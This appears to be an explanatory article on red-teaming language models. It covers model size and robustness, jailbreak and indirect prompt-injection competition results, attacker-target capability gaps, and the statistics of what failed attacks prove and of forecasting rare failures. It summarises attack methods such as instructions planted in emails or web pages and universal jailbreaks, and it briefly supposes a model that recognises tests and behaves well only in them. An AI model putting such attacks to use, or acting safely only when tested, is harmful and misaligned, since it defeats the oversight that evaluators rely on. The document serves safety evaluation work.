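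A sample of human labels is therefore a better safeguard than another automated judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method, so the sample needs to include replies from all of them. It should also include some replies the judge labeled harmless, so that people can check for harmful ones it missed.

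## Do models become harder to red team as they grow?

A larger model might be harder to attack because it is better at recognizing the purpose behind a request. It might also be easier to attack because it knows more that could do harm and follows instructions more closely, including a tester's. Ganguli and colleagues looked for an effect of size in Anthropic's 2022 exercise. They had some reason to expect larger models to do worse, since larger models had tended to produce more toxic text in their earlier work.

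Each of the four types of model came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Testers made more than 1,100 attacks on every combination:

| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by harmlessness score, while the other three types showed no trend. But the testers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any of the four types.

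### A trend in the score that training raised

The preference model that produced the harmlessness scores was also used to train the RLHF models, so the trend may show only that larger models are better at learning whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes their replies safer.

The researchers also paired each model with a preference model of the same size, so the largest RLHF model learned from the scores of a preference model with 52 billion parameters, and the smallest from one with 2.7 billion. If the larger RLHF models really were safer, the cause could have been their own size or the quality of those scores.

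The testers' ratings don't settle the question, because testers could have missed a real improvement. A tester who is refused repeatedly may start to rate a small slip as a big success. Outsiders who didn't know each model's size could have checked for this by rating conversations from all 12 models, but the study's reviewers read only conversations with two of the largest. The RLHF result is promising but tentative, especially since it covers only three model sizes.

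Differences in skill between testers probably don't explain the main results, which held after a statistical adjustment. The adjustment gave each tester a personal baseline, so that an unusually good attacker who happened to get the small models wouldn't make those models look weak. It also accounted for the job site each tester came from and how harmful the tester's written plan was. The adjustment for plans is rough because the preference model used to score them was trained on an assistant's replies, not testers' plans. A fixed baseline also wouldn't capture any improvement in testers over the eight months, while the newer types of model were being introduced.

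### Why choosing among 16 drafts worked so well

The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack at every size. This finding is better supported than the trend for RLHF because it appears in both the testers' ratings and the harmlessness scores.

Suppose that half of a model's drafts are harmful, that each draft is independent of the others, and that the preference model ranks them perfectly. The tester sees the two best of 16 drafts, so a harmful one gets through only if fewer than two are harmless, which would happen about once in 3,900 turns. Real drafts aren't independent, since a request that draws out one bad reply tends to draw out others, and the preference model makes mistakes. Even so, a model that often writes harmful drafts can seem harmless if a preference model chooses which ones testers see.

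The method also favours evasion. If someone asks a furniture shop's chatbot how to fix a bookcase to the wall, 15 drafts might give instructions of varying quality and one might suggest asking a member of staff. That suggestion can't be dangerous, so it may well get the best harmlessness score. Ganguli and colleagues suspected this kind of evasion but didn't measure how often it happened.

The largest RLHF model scored as well on harmlessness as the largest rejection-sampling model. The researchers expected the two types to behave similarly because both rely on the preference model. Rejection sampling needs extra computing for every reply, whereas RLHF needs it during training. One explanation for the trend is that RLHF teaches a model to directly write the reply that rejection sampling would have picked, and that larger models learn this better. Rejection sampling might show no trend because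 even the smallest model using it was already hard to attack.

### Size without safety training

The flat results for plain models fit later work on model size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that, in several families of models doing classification tasks such as recognising spam, larger models weren't consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

Size did help when the researchers used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks against it. Larger models needed fewer examples to gain the same robustness, but used more computing. Attackers still had the advantage at every size studied. When the defender increased the computing used for training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate with a smaller proportional increase. The researchers think that larger models with more adversarial training might eventually give defenders the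 advantage. However, spam is a much simpler matter than harmful conversation, and everyone can agree on whether a spam filter has failed.

The benefit of size can also depend on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computing an attacker needed against versions of the chatbot model Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that greater size helped more against some kinds of attack than others.

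Developers seldom publish the sizes of the leading commercial models, so most recent studies compare models by ability instead, using exam scores. A 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan allows a comparison by size because it included two of Meta's open models. Testers succeeded in 5.89% of their conversations with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 6.49% of those with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The larger model was only slightly more robust despite having nearly six times as many parameters, though the smaller model was also a later version with different training.

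### What large public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes that competition in full. For a month in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a shop's ordering system. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. This was directed red teaming, because the organisers set 44 scenarios and a goal for each. In one, the tester had to get a medical clerk's assistant to reveal another patient's records.

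Every model broke its rules in every scenario where it was tested. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, with many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but not correspondingly harder to attack. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed a good deal in robustness. Extra reasoning before each reply made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

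The UK's AI Security Institute, which sponsored the competition, states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. This figure comes from re-running a fixed selection of successful attacks, which may be harsher on the models those attacks originally succeeded against.

A later competition with live attacks had almost the same result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 people who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The testers planted instructions in something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply didn't reveal it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5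 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between GPQA score and success rate was −0.31, so ability again accounted for about 10% of the variation.

With only 13 models, that correlation is very uncertain. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.73 to 0.29, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or even go in the opposite direction. Comparing models of similar ability gives better evidence that ability doesn't alone determine how often attacks succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but testers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

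Within a single developer's range, the more capable model usually did better:

| Developer | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was likewise more capable and harder to attack than Nova 1 Premier. Models from one developer probably share much of their safety training, so comparing them isolates the effect of ability better than comparing models from different companies. Other differences can still affect the results. For example, the organisers switched off extended reasoning for Opus and Sonnet but not for Haiku, and a developer may put more safety work into its most powerful model. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

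Testers could switch between models whenever they liked, which would normally make attack success rates hard to compare. But the organisers hid the models' names and ordered the models differently for each tester, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. The number of attackers was not clearly linked to the success rate, so it is unlikely that Claude did well merely because few people attacked it.

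Models still differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Of those messages, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Among the 24 models Gray Swan ranked, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are per message, whereas those from the earlier competitions were per conversation, so comparing them can't show whether models as a whole have become more robust.

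### The gap between tester and target

A model's resistance also depends on who is attacking it. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. They used 22 attackers and 29 targets, ranging from a Llama model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. They removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse, then used four attack methods that imitate human testers to try to get the targets to comply with 50 harmful requests. They measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

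More capable attackers succeeded more often, in a nearly straight line. More capable targets gave way less often, and success fell sharply once the target's ability exceeded the attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to each target, using the best result from the four methods. Their typical curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) − 0.79,

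where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). The researchers used it to forecast how a human tester would fare, assuming that the person would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Target's exam score | Forecast success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (same as the tester) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that people will become less effective red teamers as models become more capable than they are. The pattern among the models is convincing. A curve fitted to Qwen models closely predicted the results for closed models from Google and OpenAI, which were not used to fit it. The forecast for people is much weaker, because no people took part and an exam score is a strange measure of someone's ability to persuade a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that people keep learning and reuse tricks that worked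 on earlier requests, which their four methods did not fully reproduce. They also found that attackers' success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, perhaps because psychology helps with persuasion. If so, a person who knows far less physics than a model might still red team it effectively.

Four early Llama models, which the typical curve leaves out, were much harder to attack than their exam scores predicted, but later Llama models weren't. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models refused too readily, even when requests were harmless, and that the developers trained Llama 3 8B on attacks. A weak model with heavy safety training can therefore resist a strong attacker.

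The range of models tested explains much of the apparent conflict between the strong effect of ability here and the competition results. Panfilov and colleagues compared very weak models with very strong ones, while the competitions compared leading models with one another. The leading models differed less in ability, so other influences were easier to see. Ability and safety training also tend to increase together over the years, so a study of finished models can't fully separate their effects.

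The competitions offer direct evidence that human testers differ in skill. In November 2026, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded even once, though some of the others may have hardly tried. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one participant wrote all 63 successful attacks in the largest group of near-identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not taken part, several models might have looked safer.

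Attacks that beat a strong model also tend to beat weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. A low success rate against one model may therefore mean only that its testers tried attacks suited to weaker models.

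### Added filters and deliberate effort

The developer of a chatbot may add filters to the model, which are separate programs that check requests and replies and block the harmful ones. Red teaming the finished product tests the model and its filters together, so a new version can be harder to attack even if the model itself hasn't changed.

UK AISI timed its own experts as they looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model past its safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. The experts got help with biological misuse from one system in ten minutes, but needed more than seven hours with another released six months later. UK AISI attributes such improvements mainly to extra safety training, monitoring, and faster repair of known weaknesses. Two systems are a small sample, and the attack that worked on the first was already public. But the experts also had six more months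 of practice, which should have made the second system quicker to break.

A comparison within one model is more informative because the model's size and general ability stay the same. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment by the developer, including filters and additional training. The comparison doesn't show how much each measure contributed, but it rules out intelligence as the whole explanation. UK AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its filter isn't capable enough to follow the conversation.

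Leading models from the same period can also differ greatly in how hard they are to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a test of four models with the same automated attacks. The researchers estimated the cost of finding an attack that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Breaking Grok 4.5 in every field cost $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the researchers estimated that breaking either would cost more than $14,000. Differences in intelligence can't plausibly explain a gap this large, and FAR.AI credits more than a year of investment in several layers of defence. It also found that an expert attacker could discover about ten times as many of these attacks on some models, so the low estimates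 overstate the strength of the defences.

A newer model can also be easier to attack than its predecessor. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Developers therefore have to test each new version, because they can't assume it is as robust as the last.

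### A successful attack on a stronger model can do more harm

Attack success rates don't reflect the quality of the model's answers, which attacks often reduce. A jailbroken chatbot may discuss a forbidden subject but make elementary mistakes. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by applying 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and giving them five tests of ability. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%.

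A larger or more capable model may therefore comply with harmful requests less often but provide much better help when it does. If the attack success rate halves from one model to the next, the danger may fall by less than half, or even rise, depending on what the new model can do.

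## What can be concluded when testers find little or nothing?

When a tester can't get a chatbot to misbehave, the misbehavior may be rare or the tester may be bad at finding it. This result therefore proves much less than a successful attack that the tester can repeat, which shows that the chatbot can fail in that way. Neither result gives the failure rate, but a run of unsuccessful attacks can put an upper bound on it if the attacks were independent.

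### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that every attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attack then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* of them fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. A model that complied with 1% of such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of complying with none of the 520, while a model that complied with one in 10,000 would have a 95% chance. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000.

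When 520 trials produce no failures, we can set an upper limit on the failure rate by finding the rate *p* at which that result would have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰ = 0.05 gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. At any higher rate, 520 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 0.57% a 95% upper confidence bound, and dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The bound doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%, since that chance also depends on what we had reason to believe before testing.

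The table gives the chance that a test finds no failures, and so gives false reassurance, at several true failure rates. The largest set Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
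| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If the true failure rate is 1%, 299 trials are enough to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. If the rate is one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 trials. Existing benchmarks can therefore rule out common failures but are far too small to rule out rare ones.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At the 0.57% limit, a model that passed all 520 test prompts could still fail 5,700 times in a million equally difficult queries.

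Comparing two models takes more trials than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

All these figures assume independent trials, but people who write test prompts often reword the same few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. With 25 versions of each prompt and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Results are also correlated in live testing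 when a crowdworker reuses a sentence and changes only the target of the insult.

Published results often leave out what readers need for these calculations. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts led to a reply that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates from this a failure rate of between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among all 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per reply, which matters most to users because they receive one reply at a time. Kaur examined nine such documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials.

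### When each attack depends on the last

A red teamer reads each reply before deciding what to try next, so the attacks aren't independent even if they all differ. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. A second trial requires a different tester, or the same program with a new random seed, and must carry nothing over from the first. A longer campaign is still more likely to break the model, but the number of messages can't be used as *n* in the formula.

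It is hard to say how many independent trials Anthropic's 2022 exercise contained. A tester who learned from each conversation was in effect making one long attempt, so the number may have been closer to the 324 testers than to the 38,961 attacks.

How strongly a failed campaign suggests that a model is safe depends on how often such campaigns break unsafe models and how often they break safe ones. ("Safe" here means acceptably safe, since a skilled tester may get something bad out of almost any model.) Suppose the rates are 90% and 10%. An unsafe model would then withstand a campaign 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely if the model is safe. Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the odds at nine to one that it is safe.

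Kaur measures this change in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, two bits multiply them by four, and three bits by eight. Multiplying them by nine takes about 3.17 bits. In general, if campaigns break unsafe models at rate *q*₁ and safe ones at rate *q*₀, a failed campaign provides

log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)] bits.

The last row of this table adds a weak tester to Kaur's examples:

| Unsafe models broken | Safe models broken | Evidence from one failed campaign |
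|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits |
| 90% | 90% | None |
| 5% | 1% | 0.06 bits |

If a tester breaks 90% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones, that tester's failure to break a model is no evidence of whether the model is safe. The weak tester's failure provides hardly any evidence either, because nearly every model withstands the campaign.

These rates are illustrations, not measurements of any real procedure, and Kaur works at a security company, APIsec. The arithmetic is correct, but one of the comparisons overstates the advantage of live testing. Kaur notes that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to match the 3.17 bits from a single campaign. That figure is for distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If a campaign were a series of equally good, independent attempts, halving each attempt's chance of success would lower the campaign's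 success rate from 90% to 68%, not to 10%. A tester who really achieved 90% and 10% would be distinguishing between two models that differ far more than the two in the fixed test.

The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, and releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The developer should wait until the odds that the model is safe reach a hundred to one, which takes about 6.6 bits of evidence. If each campaign had a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one, three failed campaigns would be enough, provided they were independent. They may not be, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them would withstand every campaign for the same reason.

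Measured this way, one failure does not always outweigh a clean result. Suppose we use 520 prompts to test whether a model fails 1% of the time or 0.5%. We would expect about five failures at the higher rate and two or three at the lower one. A clean result gives 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by 2.8 bits, because it is fewer than we would expect at either rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result gives only 0.4 bits of evidence for the lower rate, and a single failure gives 0.6 bits for the higher one. One failure always proves that the model can fail, but whether it is evidence for the higher rate depends on how many failures we expected.

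### Checking the testers on a model known to be unsafe

Evaluators can't tell how much a failed campaign shows about a model's safety unless they know how often such campaigns succeed against an unsafe model. Kaur recommends measuring this on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, much as a laboratory runs a blood test on a sample it knows is infected. If the testers can't break the reference model either, their failure against the new one is weak evidence that the new one is safe. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers break them.

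A handful of campaigns against the reference model gives only a rough estimate of the testers' success rate. If nine out of ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the true rate is 55% and testers break safe models 10% of the time, a failed campaign provides about one bit of evidence instead of 3.17. The reference model may also be easier to break than a new model with a subtler flaw. Estimating how often testers break safe models is even harder, because someone first has to establish that a model is safe. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible figure for that rate, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

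*ARES* (2026), which describes a system for red teaming a model and then repairing it, has a partial check of this kind. Its first round of red teaming found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5%, and a second round, after the repair, found them at 4.3%. The first figure shows that the method could break an unsafe model, so weak attacks alone don't explain the second. But this check covers only the kinds of weakness that the first round found. If the method missed another kind both times, the rate would have fallen just as steeply. The paper's conclusion that the repair removed the vast majority of "discoverable vulnerabilities" is therefore justified only if "discoverable" means discoverable by that method.

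Before checking real conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their audit found none. The threshold makes this result much more informative than a statement that nothing turned up. However, their evidence that the audit can spot a new misbehaviour comes from one past case, calculator hacking, which was fairly common, and they acknowledge that this evidence is limited.

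### How discovery slows, and what the rare finds reveal

Most exercises do find failures, and the organiser then has to decide whether it is worth looking for more. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) takes a method for this from ecology. Someone trapping insects in a rainforest soon catches the common species, then waits longer and longer for each new one. Böhme treated software testing as the same kind of search. He used a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to crash it. He ran it for a week on a program that reads image files and counted the different paths the inputs took through the code.

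| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 78% | 98% |

The estimated share rose by 20 percentage points in the second 12 hours, but by only two more in the next six days. The time since the last discovery would have been a bad guide to this slowdown. It was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, even though new paths had become ten times rarer by then.

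The estimated chance of a new path comes from the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of things seen exactly once by the number of trials. Suppose that 1,000 red-teaming attacks have produced many types of failure, 40 of which turned up only once. The result of an attack chosen at random from the 1,000 would be new to someone who had seen only the other 999 if the attack produced one of those 40 failures, but not otherwise. The chance of that is 40 in 1,000, so the next attack has about a 4% chance of revealing a new type of failure.

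The algebra gives the same answer. Say that each attack produces failure type *i* with probability *pᵢ*. The chance that *n* attacks miss this type and the next one finds it is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Adding this up over all types gives the chance that the next attack finds something new. The chance that type *i* appears exactly once in *n* attacks is *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. If we add that up over all types and divide by *n*, we get almost the same sum, with *n* − 1 in place of *n*. Therefore

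chance that the next attack finds a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of attacks).

I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many types remain unseen. It squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If 20 types had turned up exactly twice, there would be about 40² / (2 × 20) = 40 types still to find. Böhme treats this as a lower bound, because an unlimited number of even rarer types could exist without affecting the counts. Neither formula accounts for how serious the missing failures are.

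When testers find no failures, no failure type has appeared exactly once, so the method gives an estimate of zero, which is absurd after only ten attacks. Böhme avoids this by counting every path through the program, harmless or not. Any new kind of crash is also new behaviour, so the chance of new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of crash. A red-team organiser could similarly sort all the replies into types, including the harmless ones. But while a computer can record exactly which path an input took, people have to decide which chatbot replies count as the same type. The estimate will be higher if they count insults about hair and insults about shoes separately than if they count all insults as one type, because more types will appear only once.

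### Why red teaming breaks the estimate's assumptions

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the chance of each failure stays the same from one attack to the next, but red teamers try to raise that chance by learning from earlier attacks. A tester who discovers that the furniture shop's chatbot gives bad advice about bookcases will probably ask about wardrobes and bunk beds next, and find three new failures in ten minutes.

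Fuzzers that learn from their results behave the same way. About six hours into Böhme's run, the number of paths found seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000, but the fuzzer then suddenly found many more, bringing the total to over 5,000. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) report in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates "systematically and substantially" understate the risk that remains when a fuzzer adapts. An engineer who relied on them might stop a test that should run for orders of magnitude longer to be safe.

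The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program in which one rarely used branch leads to about a thousand pieces of code. The first input to reach that branch adds about a thousand pieces that have appeared only once. After 100 inputs, the estimated probability of finding something new is 10.21, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate becomes 3%. Red teamers need the same correction, because a tester who finally gets past a model's safeguards may collect a dozen kinds of harmful reply in one conversation.

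Human testers also distort the estimate by choosing what to repeat. If they retry each surprising success to make sure it is real, every failure type will have appeared at least twice. The estimate then drops from 4% to zero, although nobody has learned anything about the failures still to be found. An organiser should therefore leave confirmation attempts out of the count.

Testers' skills also differ, and the estimate applies to the next attack by the same mix of people. If 50 people make most of the attacks and run out of ideas, new failures will become rare, and a low estimate will be correct for these 50. But a pharmacist who joins the next day might quickly find five more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the team's composition, its instructions and the number of attack rounds among the factors that can significantly change what red teaming finds.

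*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the same fraction, calculated from the reports of people trying out software before its release, as an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet an unknown defect. The bound holds only if those people use the software as customers will, which red teamers don't, and even then it holds only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in 53% of runs.

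An organiser can test whether the estimate works for a particular team. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests comparing predictions with results while testing continues. With an estimate of 4%, the next 200 attacks should reveal at most about eight new types. If they reveal 20, the testers are learning or the types are badly defined, and stopping would be a mistake.

The simplest stopping rule is to choose a minimum rate of discovery in advance and stop when the rate falls below it. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of ending a fuzzing run when it finds fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. In red teaming, it would be sensible to bring in different testers before applying such a rule, because a low rate may only mean that the current ones are tired.

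When every tester pursues an assigned goal, the organiser can instead record how many strategies each one tried before the first success. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) does this for AI agents, using a method from medical research on how long patients survive. Suppose there are 100 harmful tasks. The first strategy succeeds on 20 of them, and the second on eight of the remaining 80. The share of tasks on which neither strategy has succeeded is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If testers stop after ten strategies, the remaining tasks count as having lasted for at least ten, not as safe. A later strategy might still succeed, just as a patient who is alive when a trial ends may die later. Unlike a single success rate, the resulting curve shows how much each extra strategy adds.

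### Forecasting failures in mass use

Testers can conclude little about a product that handles billions of conversations from a test of a few thousand. They can learn more from a small test by asking each question many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models, without any trick to get past their safeguards. When each model gave only its most predictable reply, Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly varied replies to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of this increase may come from the judge wrongly marking replies as harmful, since such errors add up over so many replies.

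In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences to predict failures that a test hasn't yet produced. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it draws out a given behaviour. Two queries can both look safe after one try, even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to include one with a higher probability.

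The researchers found that the worst elicitation probability tends to grow in a regular way. Its logarithm changes by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. In an invented example, the logarithm halves each time:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻² (1 in 100) | Test |
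| 10,000 | 10⁻¹ (1 in 10) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁵ (about 1 in 3) | Forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no failure, but could still predict that some query among 100,000 would produce one about a third of the time. To make such a prediction, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and calculate −log(−log *p*) for each. They fit a straight line between these values and the logarithm of the number of queries, then extend it to larger numbers of queries.

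The forecasting method was tested mainly on Claude models, using automatically written queries that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low are worse for safety than ones that are too high. This method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that also used the ordinary queries.

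These are good results for such a hard problem, but the tests were easier than a real forecast would be. The largest "deployment" was at most a thousand times the size of the test, and the method would have to extrapolate much further to cover billions of queries. To save compute, most experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, not harmful help in general. The test queries also came from the same source as the "deployment" queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Open-ended red teamers do this constantly, so their attacks are a poor basis for this kind of forecast.

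The method can still help plan red teaming. The researchers used it to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attacks from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. It picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, it was right 79% of the time.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed to measure very small probabilities. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies much more often, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. Suppose half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The original's harmful rate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about this size from 500 replies, but they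 needed access to the model's internals.

Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording can greatly change the rate of harmful replies. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about five in a trillion. For the worst of 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 in a thousand. A tester who gets a refusal to one wording has therefore learned little about the subject in general. Angell and colleagues were able to predict the worst results among unseen queries, but those were mostly rewordings of questions they had already used. Predicting results for new subjects would be a harder test.

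Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming can't supply these rates directly, because it moves towards prompts that cause extreme failures without measuring how common such prompts were to begin with. Their own method measures this by searching in stages. It might first find the worst 10% of randomly generated prompts, then the worst 10% of prompts like those, and so on. If 20% of the prompts reach the danger level after three such stages, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The researchers have used this method only for replies that were far too long or repetitive, and their prompts were strings of words chosen by a mathematical procedure. They warn that the results aren't estimates of how often failures happen in real use.

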